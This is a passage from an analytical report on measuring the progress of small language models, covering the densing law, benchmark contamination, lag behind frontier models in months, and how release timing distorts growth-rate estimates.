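So the densing law doesn't extend to factual recall, but its trend on reasoning and programming rests on other evidence. A 3.5-month doubling is therefore little help in forecasting when a phone will be able to answer questions about rare diseases offline. Limited recall matters much less if the phone can search the web.

### Most benchmarks mix the two

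Li also fitted the same kind of model to scores that developers had published on four common benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models | Gain at constant size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |

We would expect this ranking if skills improve and stored facts don't. GPQA-Diamond's questions require a lot of reasoning, and scores on it rose about 24 points a year at constant model size. The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models. The scores also come from developers, so the exact values are less reliable than the order.

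Zhang and colleagues found a similar split with a different method. For each model size and date they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. Calling this score *q*, they fitted

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *α* + *βx* + *φ*(*t*) + *δg*(*t*) + *θxg*(*t*)

Here *x* is the logarithm of the parameter count and *φ*(*t*) is a smooth trend over time. The term *g*(*t*) switches from 0 to 1 at a cut-off date, so the effect of size can differ before and after that date. The left side converts the score to log-odds, which keeps the fitted score between 0 and 100%.

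For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper boundary of scores on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. If the paper uses natural logarithms, its late-period coefficients imply that the boundary for a model ten times larger would be about 99% on MATH Level 5, a gain of 5 points, and about 76% on MMLU-Pro, a gain of 24 points.

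MMLU-Pro scores still improved by 37 points at constant size, so it is far from a pure test of stored facts. Many of its questions need calculation as well as knowledge. The same study found that base models scored close to the best fine-tuned models with the same training compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on MATH. Later training seems to add a lot of mathematical skill and comparatively little knowledge, which helps explain the difference between the two tests.

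The 94% estimate needs some caution because it falls at the very end of the period, where the fitted curve has the least data to constrain it, and because the MATH problems have been public for years, so models may have trained on them. The gain also didn't come from better methods alone. When Zhang and colleagues compared models by training compute, the mathematics boundary rose mainly at high compute budgets, with little systematic rise at low ones. A 13-billion-parameter model that scores 94% has probably had far more training than its predecessors.

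### A newer family with lower scores

Specialised knowledge can even appear to decline from one generation to the next. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, tested 45 models on questions from professional certifications in networking and industrial security. They report that Google's Gemma 3 family had a lower average than its predecessor, Gemma 2. Part of this comes from the choice of models, because they tested Gemma 3 in a 4-billion-parameter version and the smallest Gemma 2 had 9 billion. The fairest comparison is between the two 27-billion-parameter models:

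| Certification test | Questions | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco networking | 200 | 66.0% | 68.0% | +4 |
| Fortinet NSE | 141 | 50.4% | 45.4% | −7 |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | 43 | 76.7% | 67.4% | −4 |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | 53 | 43.4% | 37.7% | −3 |

The average of the four percentages fell by 4.5 points. Pooling all 437 questions reduces the fall to 2.3 points, because the largest drop came on the shortest test. On 43 questions, chance would often produce a difference of about 9 points. The scores therefore don't establish that Gemma got worse, but they make it unlikely that it got much better at this kind of question, even though the densing law would predict a sixfold rise in density over the nine months between the models.

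Another pair of models in the same data suggests rapid improvement instead. Qwen 3 14B averaged 69.7% on the four tests, and Llama 3.1 405B, released nine months earlier, averaged 69.6%. Alone, this pair implies a doubling time of less than two months. But Llama 3.1 405B was inefficient for its size, so the figure is no more typical than Gemma's decline.

The hardest questions show that a model's factual knowledge depends on more than its parameter count. On the Fortinet NSE test, which asks how to configure one company's products, no model of any size scored above 62.4%. On the hardest third of the questions about the ISA/IEC 62443 standard, accuracy hardly rose with model size. Keppler and colleagues suspect that such material is rare in the web text developers train on. If so, even a large model would have had little chance to learn it.

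### Leaked questions and practised formats

Test scores can also rise without real progress. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives the clearest recent evidence, from four open base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test and their answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model's text matched it in full.

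Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of those in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points.

This correction is too severe as an estimate of ability, since a model could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, but only about 20% of the questions had not leaked, so it solved about 86% of those. Its real loss on GSM8K might be closer to 5 points than to 74. But a model that can recite 80% of a test has probably seen the rest too, in which case the remaining questions aren't a clean sample and can't show how large the real loss is.

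The finding matters for density estimates because the densing law's restriction to base models doesn't prevent contamination if the test questions are in the main training text. A contaminated model can also set a false record, which may keep later, uncontaminated models out of the series.

Leaked test questions can raise or lower the measured rate of improvement, depending on which models' scores they inflate. Suppose true scores rise by 1 point a month for 24 months, and leaked questions add 12 points to one model's score. An analyst who compares only the first and last models will measure 1.5 points a month if the last model's score was inflated, or 0.5 if the first model's was.

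Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without using its questions. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, such tuning explained nearly all of the newer models' lead. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for tuning in current coding agents by repeating a test that makes small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. The comparison would be more informative if it included an older model that nobody could have tuned to the original tasks.

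It is easy to inflate a small model's scores by training it on the test. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes a 12-layer GPT-2, a 2019 design with about 0.12 billion parameters at that depth, which the researchers trained directly on test material from the public leaderboard HELM Lite. The model could reach strong leaderboard scores without any meaningful ability to generalise. Its capability density, calculated from those scores, would be enormous.

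### What a fresh test can show

The best protection against leaked questions is a test that didn't exist when developers trained the models. An analyst can give it to both old and new models and compare the trend with that on the old benchmark. If scores on both tests rise at a similar rate, leaked questions can't explain the progress. If scores rise only on the old benchmark, contamination and tuning become likely explanations, though the new test may also measure something different.

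A new test in a familiar format still favours models that have practised that format, so an analyst would also need to change the format or let every model practise it first.

Zhang and colleagues also used release dates, to check whether models had trained on the AIME 2025 competition problems. The problems became public in February 2025, so only models released after that could have trained on them. Across 90 models, they predicted each AIME score from the model's score on an older mathematics test and checked whether the later models beat their predictions. The later models did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.15). This result is mildly reassuring, but only for frontier models on this one test. The method couldn't detect leakage of the older test, which would have affected both groups.

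Regularly renewed tests avoid the problem of age, but their scores can be hard to interpret. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) introduced ArxivRollBench, a series of tests meant to measure how far public benchmarks overstate ability. On the fill-in-the-gap tasks of its 2026 edition, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored between 18% and 24% depending on the subject. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist, scored about 2%, below a general Llama model with 1 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a far larger model, scored exactly 0% in all eight subjects, which looks more like a failure to follow the answer format than a lack of ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's low score might have the same cause, or its skill might be narrow.

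The sample can also be too small. In several subjects, the stated uncertainties for Kimi K2.6 on the prediction tasks match what three to six answers would give. For example, a score of 80% plus or minus 18 points fits four correct answers out of five. Scores this uncertain can't be used to estimate a trend, even if the questions are new.

### Points have no fixed size

Even an uncontaminated test can distort a rate, because a percentage point isn't a fixed amount of ability. Suppose a series of models gains one level of skill every three months, and each model answers every question up to its level. One test has 10 questions at each of ten levels, so the scores are 10, 20, 30 and so on. Another has 30 questions at level 5, 30 at level 6 and 5 at each of the others, so the same models score 5, 10, 15, 20, 50, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. An analyst would see a breakthrough after a year and then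 a slowdown, but both would come from the distribution of questions across levels.

For the same reason, gains of 2 points a month on GPQA-Diamond and 0.03 on SimpleQA don't mean that reasoning improves 66 times as fast as recall. To compare the two, an analyst can divide each test's monthly gain by the number of points that doubling model size adds on that test. Li tested the densing law this way. The method expresses progress in parameters, which have the same meaning on every test, but it is only as good as the fitted relation between size and score. In Li's data, size alone explained about 90% of the variation in factual recall but only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, so the conversion is less reliable for GPQA-Diamond, where progress looks faster.

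Some measurements don't depend on the spacing of the scores. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another would not change the ranking of the models, the date a model first passed a given mark, or the number of months between a frontier model and a small model passing that mark.

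## Measuring how many months small models trail the frontier

Measuring the lag in months avoids the problem that a percentage point doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. If a frontier model first scored 50% in June and a small model first did so in December, the lag at that score is six months, however hard the questions are. Two analysts with the same data can still report very different lags, because there are two common ways to count the months.

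### Looking back and starting a clock

An analyst can look back from a small model to the first frontier model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. Or they can pick a score, such as 50%, and count the months between the first frontier model to reach it and the first small model to do so.

Microsoft's Phi 4, a model with 15 billion parameters, shows how much the results can differ. In Epoch AI's data it scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond when it came out on 12 December 2024. The first frontier model with at least that score was OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September, so looking back gives a lag of 3.0 months. But the best earlier score from a model within Epoch AI's size limit was only 38%, so Phi 4 stopped four clocks at once:

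| Score | First frontier model to reach it | Release date | Months until Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | GPT-4 Preview | 6 November 2023 | 13.2 |
| 45% | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 9.4 |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 5.7 |
| 55% | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 3.0 |

The four waits average 7.8 months, more than twice the look-back figure. Both figures are valid because they measure different things. Phi 4 performed like a frontier model from three months earlier, but someone who saw GPT-4 Preview in November 2023 and wanted the same score on a home computer had to wait 13 months.

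The size limit also affects the wait. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% in September 2024 but was excluded because Epoch AI's limit at that time was 28 billion parameters. Including it would cut the wait at a score of 40% from 13.2 months to 10.4.

Leaving out scores that small models have not yet matched makes their average lag look too short. OpenAI's o1 passed 65%, 70% and 75% on the same day, 5 December 2024. Small models reached 65% after 3.4 months and 70% after 7.3. No small model in the data had reached 75% when Epoch AI published its study on 15 August 2025, 8.3 months after o1 did. The average of the first two lags is 5.4 months, but the average of all three must be at least 6.3.

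The bias is worst for recent frontier models, because any gap that opened recently and has already closed must have been short. A chart that dates each gap by the frontier model's release will therefore tend to show the lag shrinking towards the present, even if nothing has changed. An analyst can avoid this by dating each gap by the small model's release, or by using survival analysis, statistical methods that can handle an entry such as "at least 8.3 months".

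Looking back from a small model avoids this problem because that model already exists. However, frontier scores rise in steps, so a difference of a fraction of a point can change which frontier model counts as the match and change the measured lag by months.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

In Epoch AI's single-card study, which found the average lag of 6 to 12 months, Somala and Emberson calculated the model size limits from the memory available on a card. They assumed that users store each parameter in about 0.54 bytes, which sacrifices some precision, and set aside 8.6 gibibytes for the text being processed and other software.

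That allowance covers 8,000 tokens of text. Models that write out their reasoning can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI estimates that this text alone would take up 15 gibibytes. By the same arithmetic, a 32-gigabyte card would have room for only about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. This would exclude EXAONE 4.0 32B, which had the highest GPQA-Diamond score of any small model in the study (74%), and leave Phi 4 Reasoning Plus in first place with 68.9%. Some techniques reduce the memory that long texts need, so the real limit is somewhere between 25 billion and 40 billion parameters.

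To get the lag, Somala and Emberson fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then averaged the distance between the lines in months. They did this for four measures:

| Measure | What it is based on | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
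| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags support one another less than they seem to, because the third measure contains the first two. LMArena is more independent. Its users choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the site turns their votes into Elo ratings, as in chess.

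Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than their lag on benchmarks. The longer lag on LMArena fits this warning, since benchmark tuning should do little to win votes. But voters also reward style and tone, which could explain the longer lag instead.

An average lag can also hide whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On LMArena, small models gained 125 points a year and frontier models gained 80. At those rates, small models gain in 12 months what took the frontier almost 19, so the lag shrinks by nearly seven months a year. Part of the small models' faster gain may come from the higher size limit in 2025, which let larger models into the series.

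### Do the 2026 models fit?

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists no later edition of the single-card study, but published scores allow a rough check. The table below compares small models' GPQA-Diamond scores with earlier frontier scores in Epoch AI's 2025 data. "Or more" means an even earlier frontier model may have scored the same.

| Small model | Release | Measure | Score | Matching frontier model | Lag (months) |
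|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 24 February 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | 86% | Grok 4, July 2025 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 24 February 2026 | Intelligence Index | 42 | GPT-5 (medium), August 2025 | 6.6 or more |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (35B) | 25 February 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 144.9 | o3, April 2025 | 10.3 or more |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April 2026 | Intelligence Index | 39 | GPT-5 (low), August 2025 | 7.8 or more |
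| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April 2026 | GPQA-Diamond, published by a developer | 84.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April 2026 | GPQA-Diamond, tested by Epoch AI | 76% | o3-mini, January 2025 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | August 2026 | Intelligence Index, revised | 52 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | about 4 or more |

Most of these lags fall within Epoch AI's range of 6 to 12 months, so there is no clear sign that small models have caught up or fallen further behind. This is a weak check, because several of the figures are only minimums and one relies on a different model's date. For Qwen3.5 27B, the date is the one Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* gives for a sibling model, which Alibaba also runs on its own servers in a version called Qwen 3.5 Flash.

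Gemma 4's measured lag depends on who runs the test. Alibaba published a GPQA score of 84.3% for it in a comparison with its own model, as The Decoder reported, while Epoch AI measured 76% for Google's open-weight model of the same date. Using Epoch AI's score, about 8 points lower, adds four months to the lag. Smaller differences can also matter. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0%, which was 0.3 points too low to count as a match for 84.3%. If it had counted, the lag would be 12.3 months instead of 9.9.

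A look-back lag also has to start from the first frontier model to reach the score, not the most recent one. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released only five weeks earlier. But Luna was one of OpenAI's weaker models at the time, and GPT-5.5, released in April, already scored 55 in the June results from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Starting from Luna would therefore understate the lag.

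Small models are also much further behind in factual knowledge than the combined scores indicate. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 (medium) by 55 to 46 on tasks that require a model to act over many steps, but scored −42 against GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers. Gemma 4 31B scored −45 on the same test. The lag, like the growth rate, would therefore depend on whether a benchmark tests stored facts or skills.

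### The lag grows between releases

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) looked back from major open-weight releases to find when earlier models had reached the same level on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed by 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed, although neither model had changed.

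Kimi K3.1 Pro is open but not small, so its lag doesn't apply to models that run on a home computer. The same is true of Amazon Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. It trailed the frontier by 175 days when it came out on 1 December and by 177 days two days later.

The lag grows by one day every day between releases. If each new open-weight record trails by 64 days at release and the next one follows 60 days later, the lag averages 94 days. With 180 days between records, it averages 154 days. Two groups of developers can therefore have the same lag at release but different average lags because one releases less often.

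The best small model scored 300 on the same index in early December, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. Claude Fable 5 had reached at least 323 on 9 June, so small models were at least 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi. Their best score had also hardly changed for months. Qwen 3.8 27B, available since August, scored 303 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* of 20 November.

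Scores on this index can shift by a few points without any change in the models. Nanbeige4.3-33B went from 306 to 299 between those two tables, probably because Artificial Analysis estimates all the scores together and new results move the whole scale. A shift of that size doesn't affect the comparison with Claude Fable 5, but it could change a comparison between models with closer scores.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate for open-weight models of any size includes the waiting time between releases. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of it. The average lag was four months. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average rose to six months. Comparing these lags with Raschka's requires knowing whether each estimate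 includes the waiting time and what it counts as a match.

### A constant lag passes on every change of pace

With a constant lag, small models repeat every change in the frontier's pace, as the invented family D did. If *F*(*t*) is the frontier's score at time *t*, *S*(*t*) the small models' score and *L* the lag, then

*S*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*)

The frontier has improved unevenly. In Epoch AI's data, the best GPQA-Diamond score rose from 62% to 75% in the 12 weeks between o1-mini and o1, but the next 12 points took seven months. If small models had trailed the frontier by a constant 7.4 months, they would have reached 62% in late April 2025 and 75% in mid-July, then slowed down. Instead, they passed 62% by February, at least ten weeks early, and reached 74% on 15 July, close to the predicted date. The lag therefore varied, and small models improved more smoothly than the frontier had.

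The gap in scores can change even if the lag is constant. With a lag of *L* months, the gap is whatever the frontier gained during the last *L* months, so it widens when the frontier accelerates. Suppose the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every seven months, and small models trail by seven months. Small models can then always complete tasks half as long, so the difference is one hour when frontier models can complete two-hour tasks and eight hours when they can complete sixteen-hour tasks.

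### Gaps that close and gaps that grow

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the gap in scores will eventually close even if the largest companies keep increasing their spending much faster than everyone else. They compare a frontier developer whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. "Meek" refers to the budget, not the number of parameters, so a meek model isn't necessarily small in this report's sense.

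Both developers benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better training methods (a factor of 2.8). The meek developer's effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, therefore grows by a factor of *a* = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 a year. The frontier developer's grows by *b* = 3.9 × 3.57 = 14. Loss falls as effective compute rises, so after *t* years the difference in loss is

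Δ*L*(*t*) = *A* · (*a*^*t* · *C*₀)^(−*α*) − *A* · (*b*^*t* · *C*₀)^(−*α*)

where *C*₀ is the compute both start with, and *A* and *α* come from published scaling laws. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference must too, but it grows first. With the paper's constants, it peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. An older scaling law with a smaller *α* delays the peak to about ten years.

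In this model, the lag in months keeps growing even as the gap in loss disappears. The frontier's effective compute after *s* years is *b*^*s* · *C*₀, and the meek developer reaches that amount after *s* · ln *b* / ln *a* = 1.93*s* years. A level that takes the frontier two years takes the meek developer almost four, and one that takes the frontier ten years takes the meek developer more than nineteen. The lag stays constant only if the follower's effective compute grows as fast as the frontier's, so a steady lag for small models is not evidence that cheap models catch up without more spending. Epoch AI lists the fast growth in open-weight models' training, along with distillation, among the reasons for the short lag.

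The evidence on whether small models are catching up with the frontier is mixed so far. Gundlach and colleagues found rapid convergence on MMLU-Pro when they compared the best model overall with the best in a fixed price range. When they compared models by parameter count, the data were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or growing. Their theory predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, so a gap that is still growing doesn't yet contradict the theory.

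Whether a gap closes also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a score rises smoothly with compute and has an upper limit, the gap must eventually shrink to zero, because both developers approach the same limit and the frontier developer nears it first. If the score has no upper limit and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Going from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations raises log log *C* by only 0.69.

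The same two models can be converging on one measure and diverging on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a single mistake ruins it. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish half the time has ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. The table shows what happens when two models both cut their error rates to a tenth:

| | Correct steps, weaker model | Correct steps, stronger model | Gap | Longest task, weaker model | Longest task, stronger model | Gap |
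|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| After | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09 points | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The gap in accuracy shrinks to a tenth, while the gap in task length grows tenfold. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two programmers. One checks the model's work after every short task and will eventually notice little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so the stronger model remains worth paying for.

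These results describe the long run. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap on a capped measure can widen for years before it narrows, and that convergence slows if leading companies keep their best methods secret. They also assume that frontier spending keeps growing exponentially.

For anyone preparing for misuse, the right measure depends on how the harm arises. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangerous abilities do most of their harm once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to reproduce a software vulnerability reliably. In that case, the right measure is how many months pass before a small model crosses the threshold, even if frontier models are far ahead by then. If defenders also use AI, the gap between their models and the attackers' models matters as well.

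## Checking whether releases are regular, and correcting for their timing

Estimates of growth rates and lags depend on release dates, which developers choose for many reasons besides a model being finished. These choices matter because families don't all release models at even intervals with similar gains, as the release dates and GPQA-Diamond scores of four families show.

### Four families, release by release

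Models within one family share a developer, but they can still differ in size and in whether they write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. In Epoch AI's single-card data, Mistral's reasoning model Magistral Small scored 64% in June 2025. Mistral Small 3.2, a standard model of the same size that answers directly, came out ten days later and scored 51%. The Mistral Small line had gained the same 13 points over nine months, so ending the series with Magistral would double the measured gain.

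The table therefore marks every step that changes the mode. Dates and scores up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI. For 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* gives 84.3% for Gemma 4 31B and 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B. The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team gives 89.2% for Qwen3.8 27B and 87.8% for Qwen3.6 27B. The 86% for Qwen3.5 27B is an independent result from Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026).

| Step | Mode | Days between releases | Gain (points) | Gain per month |
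|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2 → 3 | standard | 135 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 → 3.1 | standard | 46 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | standard | 95 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Phi 3 Medium → Phi 4 | standard | 233 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| Phi 4 → Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | changes to reasoning | 139 | 11.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 3 27B | standard | 261 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | changes to reasoning | 386 | 41.9 | 3.3 |
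| QwQ 32B Preview → QwQ 32B | reasoning | 98 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| QwQ 32B → Qwen3 32B | reasoning | 54 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 32B → Qwen3.5 27B | reasoning | 301 | 19.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B → Qwen3.6 27B | reasoning | about 51 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B → Qwen3.8 27B | reasoning | about 120 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

QwQ was the Qwen team's earlier line of reasoning models. The date used for Qwen3.6 27B is 16 April 2026, when its sibling Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came out, according to a copy of Qwen's news list on OproAI. Qwen3.8 27B followed in mid-August.

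Neither the intervals between releases nor the gains look regular. The intervals range from 46 to 386 days, and the gains range from −1.2 to 24.5 points even excluding the two steps that change the mode.

A single model family has too few releases to show much about whether they are regular. Mistral's first three intervals look fairly even, but cutting the same 276 days at two random points would give three pieces at least this even about 19% of the time. We therefore can't tell from these intervals whether Mistral followed a loose schedule or none. Qwen's five intervals average 125 days with a standard deviation of 103 days, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.82. Random timing would typically give a ratio of about 0.9.

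Longer waits between releases tended to bring larger gains. Across the ten steps that keep the mode the same, the correlation between interval and gain is 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none. This is some evidence against the idea that each new model beats its predecessor by a fixed amount, however long the wait. But the correlation depends heavily on two steps, Phi 3 to Phi 4 and Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, and falls to 0.45 without them.

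The gain from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was six times the previous one. But Gemma 3 had no reasoning mode, as Artificial Analysis points out, so these scores don't show how much Gemma 4 would have gained without one. Qwen's scores barely rose in its last two steps, mainly because scores near 90% leave little room to rise. In Qwen's own comparison, the step from 3.6 to 3.8 brought 1.4 points on GPQA-Diamond but 28.9 points (from 13.3% to 42.2%) on DeepSWE, a test of programming agents. Whether gains per release look regular therefore depends on the test as well as the model family.

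The other families are hard to extend. Mistral AI released Mistral Small 4 on 16 March 2026, 269 days after version 3.2, but it is too large for the size class. Microsoft added a 15-billion-parameter model for images and text (VentureBeat, *Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B to know when to think*), but it is another version of Phi 4 rather than a new generation.

### The rate depends on where the window starts and ends

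Suppose a developer releases a model every nine months and each one scores 10 points higher than the last. The true rate is 10 × 12/9, or 13.3 points a year. A 12-month window contains either one release or two, so an analyst who adds up the gains inside it gets 10 or 20 points a year.

Two thirds of the possible 12-month windows contain one release and a third contain two. The average rate over all of them is correct, but any single window gives a rate 25% too low or 50% too high. A 24-month window gives 10 or 15 points a year. A 36-month window always contains four releases, so it gives the correct rate.

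Measuring from one release to another avoids this problem in the example, but it ignores the time since the last release. Mistral Small's rate of 17 points a year covers only the period up to version 3.2. On 25 November 2026, ChangeRadar's *Mistral* still listed the much larger Small 4 as the current version, so the line had gone 523 days without a new model under 40 billion parameters. Extending the window to that date spreads the 13-point gain over 799 days instead of 276 and lowers the rate to 6 points a year.

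The lower figure describes progress for people who wanted to run the latest Mistral Small at home. It understates what Mistral could build, because the company also released small models under other names.

The gap in scores between open-weight and closed models, like the lag in months, is usually smallest just after an open-weight release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle". It puts the best open-weight model five points behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's capability index on 1 September 2026, compared with an average gap of eight points.

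### A shrinking wait makes progress look faster

Let *u* be the month in which a model finished training, *w* the wait before its release, and *t* = *u* + *w* the release date. If scores rise by *b* points for every month of training date, then

*S* = *a* + *b* · *u* = *a* + *b* · (*t* − *w*)

If the wait is always the same, the line on a chart of release dates is lower by *b* · *w* but has the same slope. A developer that always waits six months therefore seems to be six months behind, but its measured rate of progress is correct.

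If the wait changes steadily, so that *w* = *w*₀ + *k* · *t*, the slope changes too:

*S* = (*a* − *b* · *w*₀) + *b* · (1 − *k*) · *t*

If the wait shrinks from six months to two over a series lasting 24 months, then *k* = −4/24. The series fits 28 months of progress into 24 months of releases, so the measured slope is 7/6 of the true one, and a true doubling time of 4.1 months comes out as 3.5.

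If developers start testing their models for longer before release, progress measured by release date will seem to slow even if training methods keep improving at the same rate.

Waits that vary at random have a smaller effect. They add noise to the dates, which slightly flattens a fitted line. If training dates are spread evenly over 24 months and the waits have a standard deviation of two months, the fitted slope is about 8% too low. If the training dates are spread over 48 months instead, the slope is only 2% too low.

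### Variants can count one advance several times

Developers often release the same advance in several sizes or settings. Epoch AI's data contain three Qwen3 models from 29 April 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* counts one release, Qwen3.8 27B, as four models because users can choose how much it reasons before answering.

Suppose four generations come out six months apart and score 40, 50, 60 and 62. The table compares a line fitted to one model per generation with a line fitted when the third generation has six variants, all scoring 60.

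| | One model each | Six variants of the third |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 4 | 9 |
| Estimated gain per year | 15.2 points | 16.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.3 to 27.1 | 11.7 to 21.3 |

The estimate rises by 9% because the line moves towards the generation that did well for its date. The bigger problem is that the confidence interval shrinks to 40% of its original width, although the five extra data points contain no new information. A reader who saw nine points close to a line would trust the trend far more than they should.

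Variants distort the estimated trend less when an analyst fits it only to models that set a record, as Epoch AI did in its single-card study, because only the best variant can set the record.

### Why a finished model may wait

A few developers have explained their delays. OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model in June 2025, but that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it until later in the summer, saying the researchers had achieved something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, Altman postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The smaller of the two resulting models, gpt-oss-20B, came out on 5 August.

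Only the second postponement clearly delayed a model that was ready for release. OpenAI may still have been improving the model during the first, in which case a later date is correct.

The delays may have changed the record series on one measure but not on another. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-20B scored 62%, below the 68.9% that Phi 4 Reasoning Plus had already scored in April. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, gpt-oss-20B scored 49, one point above the best small model listed for June in Epoch AI's data. It would have set a record in June, but by August two others had scored 51 and 53. A delay of weeks can therefore remove a model from a record series.

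Mistral also delayed the weights of its Large 4 model in 2026. The model has a trillion parameters, so it is far from small, but it shows how one model can have two release dates. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* announced a public preview on the company's own servers on 6 October and promised the weights for the end of the month. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company would use the roughly three weeks in between for testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities.

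Mistral also kept training the model during that time. The extra training had raised its coding and cyber defence scores by the time the weights came out, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. An analyst who combines the preview date with the final scores would count three weeks of progress before it happened.

Alibaba has released small models in the opposite order. When Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen3.6-27B, people could already download the weights, but its own hosted version was still "coming soon". For someone who wants to run a model at home, the date the weights were released is the one that matters, so an analyst should use it for every model in the series.

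#### Product events and anniversaries

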